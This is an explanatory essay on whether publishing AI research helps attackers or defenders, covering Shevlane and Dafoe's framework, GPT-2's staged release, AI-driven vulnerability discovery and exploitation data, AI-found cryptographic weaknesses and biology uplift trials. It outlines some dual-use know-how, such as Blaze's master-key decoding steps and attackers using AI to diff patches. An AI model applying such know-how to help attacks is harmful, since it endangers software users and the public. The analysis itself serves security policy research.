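# The offense-defense balance of AI research: does publishing it help attackers or defenders?

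## How Shevlane and Dafoe weigh a publication

The offense-defense balance of AI research is the extent to which a published finding, tool or model helps people who want to do harm compared with people who want to prevent it. AI researchers habitually post their papers online, and often the code and finished model too, for anyone to download. This speeds up science, but it also gives fraudsters, propagandists and hostile states access to the same material. Whether publishing makes the world safer depends on which side gets more use out of it.

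The term "offense-defense balance" comes from international relations, where the offense has the advantage when a state can more easily destroy a rival's army and take its land than protect its own, and the defense has it when protecting is easier. The balance can be measured by how much a country must spend on defensive forces to offset each dollar its neighbor spends on attack. If the amount is well under a dollar, countries can make themselves safe without frightening each other, but if it is well over, each has a reason to arm early and strike first. Governments can misjudge the balance badly. Before 1914, European leaders generalized from Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected the attacker to win quickly again.

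In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) applied the idea of an offense-defense balance to knowledge rather than weapons. They ask whether publishing a result helps attackers do harm more than it helps defenders stop them. The security value of disclosure is its net effect on harm from misuse, and it can be negative. Applying the idea to knowledge changes what there is to measure, because much depends on how many attackers and defenders already know the result and so gain nothing from its publication.

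### The quarrel over GPT-2

A dispute in 2019 prompted the paper. That February, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, the 1.5 billion numbers set during training. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. In May it settled on what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger versions step by step and study the effects of each, while outside partners worked with the biggest ones. It released the full model in November.

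OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and publishes once the maker has a fix. Critics also drew on computer security. fast.ai's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, and its title uses the security term for a flaw that attackers know about before the maintainers do. Researchers at the software company Salesforce, who released a slightly larger model in September 2019, likened their openness to information security research, where defenders need the dangerous tools to guard against them. Shevlane's later doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, records that argument along with interviews with many of the people involved.

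The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the analogy useless because there is no vendor to notify about believable fake news and the weakness lies in society as a whole. But it reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI. Since no patch was coming, it saw no waiting period that would make things safer, and it wanted academics to have the full model.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of GPT-2 and put the weights online in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues stressed that the two students had no earlier experience in language modeling and that the training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that an overwhelming number of other people could do the same, and that large models were the best available means of spotting machine-written text.

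Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions of computer security along with its vocabulary, without checking whether the conditions that make openness work for software flaws also hold for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework lists those conditions.

### What attackers gain

The list begins with counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker would have had the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it independently or by getting it from other attackers. The higher that chance, the less the publication helps attackers. The chance is often high for software flaws, because criminals and spy agencies look for the same flaws as honest researchers and trade what they find.

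GPT-2 is a mixed case. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, which looks like independent discovery on a large scale. But the factor concerns attackers, and the replications mainly show that competent researchers could do it. In November OpenAI reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do so. A state agency could presumably have trained its own model, while the would-be spammers seem to have been waiting for one they could download.

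New knowledge from a publication helps attackers only if they can use it, an ability Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. It depends on whether attackers follow and understand the research (receptiveness), whether the publication gives them everything they need or leaves them short of money, materials or skill (sufficiency), and how much work it takes to turn the published use into a harmful one (transferability). GPT-2 was easy to adapt to a harmful use. It was not designed for propaganda, but researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that a little further training could make it produce synthetic propaganda for four ideologies.

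These two attacker factors offset each other. The most capable attackers can use almost anything that is published, but they might well have found it themselves. The least capable would learn the most from a publication but can't use what they learn. A publication therefore helps most the people in between, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle group the Goldilocks zone.

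Who falls in the zone depends on the form of the publication. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2019) sorted potential abusers into three tiers: amateurs with few resources, people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups of the kind states sponsor. A paper alone mostly helps readers who can write the code, collect the data and pay for the computing. Publishing the code removes the first of these requirements, while publishing the weights removes nearly all of them and so brings amateurs into the zone.

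The replications give some idea of how hard each obstacle was to overcome. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who also tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80 percent of what he needed, and that the main bottleneck was computing power, which Google gave him for free. Nvidia, the chipmaker, published code for training models of this type in August 2019 but withheld the weights. Gokaslan reckoned that a high-school student with Nvidia's code and enough money could do the job. On that evidence, a lab that publishes its code and withholds its weights mostly screens out people without money, which is a poor substitute for screening out people with bad intentions. Some skill still mattered, since Leahy's copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, according to the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019).

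### What defenders gain

Publishing also does little for defenders if they would have had the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Staged release gives some defenders the knowledge before general publication. OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to four research organizations months before the public got it, and it published about 250,000 sample outputs from each size of model so that anyone could study detection without having the weights. Once defenders have what they need privately, general publication helps them less but helps attackers just as much. However, somebody has to choose the defenders in advance and may leave out the person with the best idea.

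Shevlane and Dafoe add a factor for the resources that go into finding a solution, since publication can recruit people who would never have worked on the problem. Many such people are available in software. Few were available for machine-written text in early 2019, though the GPT-2 affair probably increased their number.

The remaining factors are whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it. Having more people look for a solution helps only if there is one to find. For GPT-2, the outlook was discouraging on both factors. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone, and teaching the public to read more skeptically is slow.

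### Locks, bombs and the verdict on AI

Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields to show how much the effect of a publication depends on whether a remedy exists and what it costs. A software maker can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every user over the internet. Master-keyed locks are harder to fix. Each lock in a master-keyed building opens with two keys, the tenant's and the master, and in 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a way for a tenant to work out the master. The tenant cuts copies of their key that differ at a single notch, tries each possible depth, and notes which new depth still opens the door, which is the master key's depth at that notch. Repeating the test along the blade gives the whole key. The attack needs a file and some blank keys. To remedy the flaw, owners must pay to replace or rebuild the locks door by door, and many will never hear of the problem.

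Nuclear engineering is worse again. Someone who publishes a better bomb design gives defenders nothing like a patch, because no one can update a city to withstand the blast. What protects people there is a failure of sufficiency on the attackers' side, since a paper does not come with enriched uranium. (Some viruses for which no vaccine exists raise a similar problem.)

AI research falls at different points in this range. A model that finds bugs threatens software, which people can patch, while a model that imitates people threatens their trust in what they read and hear, which no one is responsible for repairing. Because so many feared misuses of AI have social or physical targets, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will lower security more often in AI than in computer security. This comparison could hold even if most AI papers are harmless or useful to defenders.

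The claim also covers only misuse. The security value of disclosure leaves out every other benefit of open science, and these can be large. The text collection that Gokaslan and Cohen assembled for their copy of GPT-2 was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). The calculation also leaves out structural risks, in which a technology does harm without being misused, by changing incentives (by speeding up an arms race, for example). The paper discusses accidents only in an appendix. The forum post *Link and commentary: The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) says that the paper avoids explicitly mentioning global catastrophe, and guesses that this was deliberate, to keep a mainstream audience.

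### If somebody else will publish anyway

The step most open to dispute in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is that it leaves out the chance that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, though it counts the chance that attackers will get the knowledge without any publication. They exclude the first possibility, which they call counterfactual publication, because they think the useful question is what rule the whole research field should follow.

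Suppose ten labs reach the same dangerous result one month apart. The first lab can truthfully say that keeping quiet would delay attackers by only a month, since the second lab is about to publish. The second can say the same about the third. If each lab reasons this way, the first publishes and attackers get the result immediately. If all ten keep quiet, attackers wait at least ten months unless they discover the result themselves, a possibility the framework does count. Each lab estimates its own effect correctly, but together the estimates leave out nearly all of the harm.

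Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, start from the single release. Foundation models are large models that other people adapt to many tasks, and the open ones have weights that anyone can download. The paper's central notion is marginal risk: how much an open model adds to the risk that society already runs from closed models or from older technology such as web search. An analyst should

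1. name the threat and the likely attackers,
2. establish how much risk exists without open models,
3. establish what defenses exist,
4. give evidence of the added risk,
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition,
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The standard spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, presents it to practitioners as the key lesson of an earlier brief by some of the same researchers.

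Marginal risk analysis largely restates the 2020 framework. Under both, a model does no harm by repeating what an attacker can read on Wikipedia, and it matters whether defenders can respond. They differ on what belongs in the baseline. Marginal risk is measured against the world as it stands, including other developers' releases, so every release raises the baseline for the next one. A long series of releases can therefore add a lot of risk even if each one adds little enough to pass the test.

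GPT-2 is a small example of how the measured effect of a release depends on the baseline. In a survey that scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten, the medium version got 6.07, the large version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model. The gain over the medium version was more than four times as big, and the large version was part of the baseline only because OpenAI had released it in August. Most progress in AI is incremental, so many publications could be defended in the same way. One researcher, quoted in Shevlane's thesis, mocked OpenAI's original decision to withhold the full model by saying that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on one benchmark by 0.8 points, so it must be dangerous now. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging whole strands of research instead of single papers. This deals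 with the problem in principle, but someone still has to decide where a strand begins.

The right question depends on who is asking and what they control. A government, a conference or a group of labs that can enforce an agreement should ask what rule the field should follow, because it can bring that rule about. For a developer who cannot bind anyone else, marginal risk is the better guide. If an equivalent model is already public, or certainly will be, holding back achieves little and gives up the benefits of release. It is poor advice to tell that developer to act as if a rule were in force when nobody follows it.

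The harder cases lie between these, where a developer cannot command the others but may influence them. In 2019, the AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 matched OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, though AI21 said openly that it thought the risk overstated. Leahy first announced that he would publish his copy, and he was still inclined to do so after a long call with OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed his mind by arguing that, although GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, the field needed a norm of caution before something dangerous came along. Leahy withheld the model to support that norm. The Brown students and Salesforce did not go along. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

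He also explains why more was unlikely. At one leading machine-learning conference in 2020, about 1,000 papers came from nearly 500 organizations, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Google's cloud division had a commercial interest in having GPT-2 copies run on its chips and provided free computing to make them. Fewer groups would have to agree as models get more expensive to train, and GPT-3 cost at least ten times as much as GPT-2. So the exclusion in the 2020 framework is easier to defend for the most expensive models, where a handful of developers could plausibly keep to a rule, than for work that two students can repeat over a summer.

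### Factors without weights

Even with the baseline settled, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does not by itself determine whether to publish, because it lists factors without weighting them. Two readers could agree that GPT-2 was easy to replicate, easy to misuse and hard to defend against, and still disagree about releasing it, because the framework doesn't specify how much replication by researchers should count against the lack of a remedy. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that their marginal-risk method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it offers no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk and doesn't help with unforeseen dangers. Under the 2020 forum commentary, one reader worried that such frameworks might replace original thought with box-checking. The commentary's author answered that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework mostly helps people organize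 their thinking, which seems a fair but modest claim.

In a later paper, *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane argues that the debate over publication had focused on which information to share or withhold, when the better question is how to structure people's access to the technology. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who keeps the file on its own servers can let others use the tool remotely, watch for abuse, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall them, and the developer can no longer watch for abuse or withdraw capabilities.

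Withholding selected pieces of information is much less precise, because know-how rarely divides into a harmless part and a harmful part. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because they worried about what it might say. Users couldn't generate any text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they could use the full chatbot.

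In the terms of the 2020 framework, structured access to a model is meant to help defenders more than attackers. One objection is that it gives the developer too much power as gatekeeper, and Shevlane replies that governments or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access. Controls on one company's servers also restrain an attacker only until someone else posts the weights of a comparable model, which is the same condition that decided how well staged release worked.

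## Software: who gains when AI finds the flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help defenders most in software, because patches are easy to distribute. AI has made flaws much easier to find for both defenders and attackers. Which side gains more depends on how thoroughly each searches and what happens to a flaw after a defender finds it.

### Searching the same code

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of the search for zero-days, here meaning flaws that only the attacker has found. The defender is everyone with an interest in patching the software, taken together. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find A and D of them at random. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

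min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days when each side finds two flaws, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 when each finds nine. When both sides search lightly, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has found nearly everything the attacker has. Better tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, so in this model they help attackers first and defenders later.

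An older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla fits the early part of that curve. Rescorla held that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so finding them barely reduces the number of flaws attackers have. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds while the search covers a small share of the flaws, but it stops holding as coverage grows.

They assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides run similar AI tools, however, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors defenders. They also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search. This overstates defenders' chances, because in real software they must find flaws faster than new ones arrive. A third assumption, that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort, matters less because the basic pattern also holds with diminishing returns.

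The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a patch and somebody else has to install it. A small extension, which is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, allows for this by adding q, the share of the defender's finds that people really repair. If each side finds a flaws, the attacker has a × (1 − qa/N) usable ones. For a system with ten flaws, this gives:

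| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all finds (q = 1) | If they repair 80% (q = 0.8) | If they repair half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.52 | 4.95 |

The attacker's total peaks when each side finds N/(2q) flaws. If q is one half or less, that peak is at or beyond N, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker until all N flaws are found. In the extended model, then, better search tools eventually favor defenders only if repair keeps up.

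### A head start for defenders

Defenders can avoid much of the stretch that favors attackers if they get the better tool first. In the 2019 formula, if the defender goes from finding five of ten flaws to finding nine while the attacker still finds five, the expected number of zero-days falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. A group of large US firms got early access for defensive work on their own and open-source software.

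In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these firms, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from its models and that had only weaker AI tools. Mosk counted the flaws each firm publicly disclosed in the six months before and the six months after the launch, and measured how much more the count changed at the Glasswing firms. The difference is the effect of access if the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate. As a check, Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

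Disclosures at the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month over a baseline of 29. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws. Finds credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders. Some of the benefit probably spread, because independent researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code moved to other companies' software, where they did not have to compete with the model.

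The results on attackers look just as favorable at first. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure ("zero-days" in exploitation statistics) fell by about 70 percent.

But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. A company that finds a flaw by scanning its code did not find it by noticing an attack, so a large batch of scanned flaws lowers the zero-day share even if attackers carry on as before. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than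 established". Zero-days could still fall later, since before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of those they used in 2026. The Glasswing firms together have only about four zero-days a month, too few for six months of data to reveal even a large drop.

Anthropic also chose the firms, which were some of the world's biggest software makers. When Mosk instead compared them with 26 large firms outside China, the rise in disclosures was about 40 percent, over a shorter period that ended in May. Mosk could see when a maker issued a patch, but not whether anyone installed it.

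Some evidence suggests that repair was already falling behind. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a wider gap. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploitation, could match only 126 published flaws to more than 23,000 Glasswing findings. This gap suggests a long queue, but it does not measure q, because some findings may be false alarms and public records often omit who or what found a flaw.

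### What attackers did in 2026

Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview during Mosk's study, but they had other models and could read every disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures. Monthly disclosures across the industry doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's analysts saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

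Attackers still used only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But that low share is not very reassuring if the number of flaws they use is rising, just as the falling share in Mosk's data was weak evidence of fewer attacks. Google's analysts attribute most of the growth to flaws that were already public. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

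Hacktron, a defensive AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

Publication therefore makes slow repair more harmful than it appears in the table above, which counts only flaws that attackers find themselves. In the middle row, each side finds five of the ten flaws and defenders repair half of theirs. If defenders also publish everything they find, attackers learn of the flaws that defenders have found but not repaired, and the number attackers can use rises from 3.75 to 5. Publication adds no danger for a user who installs every patch immediately.

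Users have little time to protect themselves after a flaw is disclosed. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. For exploited high-severity flaws, the average gap between disclosure and exploitation was three days. VulnCheck's median was longer, at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, but VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws of every kind, while Rapid7 tracked 43 serious new ones. Both firms describe attackers who move quickly when a flaw is worth the effort.

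It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing an operational part, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers were using by the day the flaw was published fell from 28.93 percent in 2025 to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. That share should have risen if AI were mainly helping attackers find flaws before the software's makers did.

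Attackers already use AI to find and exploit software flaws. A suspected Russian-speaking attacker used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026). Ahmed (2026), citing the security firms GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber, reports in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* that the attacks used two zero-days and reached 48 countries. In May, The Next Web reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a logic error that conventional scanners passed as correct. The group planned to exploit it widely, but Google found the flaw first and alerted the vendor. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit from this kind of overlap, where both sides find the same flaw.

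### Why repair is harder to automate

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a working exploit or malware making contact from inside the target. Automated systems do well on tasks with such clear feedback. Defenders often have no comparable signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody attacked.

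Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses little when an exploit fails, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to approve each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

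This argument applies better to organizations that run software than to companies that make it. A software maker can test a patch on its own machines before shipping it, and many flaws produce a clear signal, such as a crash. A hospital or a factory has to install the patch on systems that people are using. If it installs updates once a month, it applies a patch about two weeks after release on average. Rapid7 found that 71 percent of the exploitation it tracked began within one week. In the extended model, such an organization has a low q during the days when a high q matters most.

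When Chismon made his forecast, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin. Google's figures, published a week later, show a rise in the number of flaws exploited. They don't measure the number of attacks, because attackers may use one flaw against a single victim or thousands.

### Defenses behind the patch

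An unpatched flaw does less damage if an attacker who uses it then runs into something else. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how much such layers help when AI lets attackers make enormous numbers of attempts, each different from the others. Suppose a target has n defenses, such as a firewall, a password and an intrusion alarm, and an attempt gets past any one of them with probability p. It gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. Over N attempts (N now counts attempts, not flaws), the chance of at least one breach is

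L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an attacker makes five attempts against ten weak defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance of a breach is about one in a thousand. If the attacker makes five million attempts, the defender can keep the chance about that low by using 27 such defenses, or by keeping ten and making each one fail only about 11 percent of the time. In this model, defenders can offset a millionfold increase in attacks with a much smaller increase in defense.

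The formula holds only if the defenses fail independently, and real ones often share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens all of them. If one attempt in 10,000 defeats every layer at once, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, however many layers there are. Attackers can also get in through the defenses themselves. Network edge devices, a group that includes firewalls, accounted for 68 of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count, and 34 of Rapid7's 43 required neither a login nor any action by a user.

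Lohn also considers attackers who remember how to beat each defense once they have done so. The number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of defenses, so safety depends on detecting them before they get through. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers facing 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break. If every attempt carries a 5 percent risk of detection, the chance that any attacker gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling either the detection rate or the number of defenses cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million.

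Lohn's results on speed give Chismon's argument more support. In the version of the model where each layer only delays the intruder until someone notices, speeding up both sides equally doesn't change the odds that a single attack succeeds, though faster attackers can make more attempts. But if the two sides start out equally fast and only the attacker's speed doubles, the chance of getting through ten layers rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150. A defender who must wait for human approval before expelling an intruder could easily fall that far behind. However, defenders can also slow the attacker down by locking accounts after failed logins or limiting how fast data can leave the network.

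Large companies and governments can afford many layers of defense and people to watch them. A small organization with one exposed server therefore gets much less help from Lohn's reply to slow patching.

### When the flaw is in the cryptography

Once an attacker has intercepted a message, usually only its encryption protects it. A weakness in a cryptographic scheme can also affect every product that uses the scheme. In 2026 AI began to find such weaknesses, and its developers had to decide which to publish.

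The easiest decision about publishing concerned HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours for about $100,000, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers had no systems to use the attack on. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, the US might have adopted a weak standard.

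Flaws in cryptography already in use are hard to fix because companies have to change the scheme in every device and program that relies on it, and two machines can only switch if both support the replacement. Switching also doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses of this kind, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not announce a pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

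The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a rival lab or a foreign agency can find the same weakness, a pause leaves defenders ignorant without protecting them. This argument gives weaker support for publishing the details at once, since even a few months' lead over attackers helps the people replacing a vulnerable scheme.

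In cryptography, unlike in most fields, a useful warning can be separated from the dangerous details. A bank can stop using a scheme without learning how the attack works. US officials urged a faster switch that week but said that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). However, other researchers, including hostile ones, can learn from even a bare warning that there is something to find. Restricting the details also keeps most outside cryptographers from checking the findings or testing whether the replacements share the weakness.

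## Biology: who gains when AI helps with design and laboratory work

Biology has a reputation for favoring attackers, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to develop, test and make a vaccine, then give it to millions of people. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that repairing a living thing takes more understanding than breaking it, that a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe, and that defenders must prepare for every threat an attacker might pick. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore doubts that broad access to AI would strengthen defenders enough to keep up with attackers.

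Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They cite one study for this, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology: Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Judging by its subtitle, the study compares general advantages, which is weaker support than a measurement of what AI adds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also call the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI uncertain.

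Most of these arguments also assume that the attacker already has a working pathogen. Getting one takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill, so the effect of AI depends partly on how much of the missing skill it can supply, and to whom.

### Explaining and designing

Chat models explain procedures and help people work out why an experiment failed. They mainly raise what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption capacity, so they could most help people with little training. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data that generate designs for new proteins or whole genomes. Many of the designs don't work, so the user needs a laboratory and the skill to test them. Researchers have used one such model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria.

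Most biological design tools are open-weight, so their developers can't monitor for misuse the way makers of hosted chat models can. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. The distinction between the two kinds of help is also weakening, because developers are adding chat interfaces that let people with less expertise use the design tools.

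### Novices at the bench

The best evidence on untrained people comes from a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial measured uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as web search. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without human guidance on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

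Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

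So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 specialists beforehand, and their forecasts of 12 and 27 percent were also too high. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

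AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices, 10 without scientific backgrounds and 47 with such backgrounds, on eight sets of biology problems. Novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice. Consistent with this, both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a second cause in the participants' chats and notebooks: the models often gave wrong advice.

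In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before starting the bench work. Only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished. The original analysis counted 56 people who had asked for the right pieces, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but the notebooks show that many of them had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. People who planned well may also have been better at bench work, so 41 percent probably overstates how many of the others would have finished with a workable plan.

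According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, although better advice would not help the 59 percent who failed despite having a workable plan.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices acquire biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in a test by Anthropic that year, models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon.

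### People who already have the skill

The Active Site trial doesn't settle how much AI helps trained biologists, who may get more from the same model because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. That large gain in one procedure is weak evidence about a whole project, where other steps may take most of the time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

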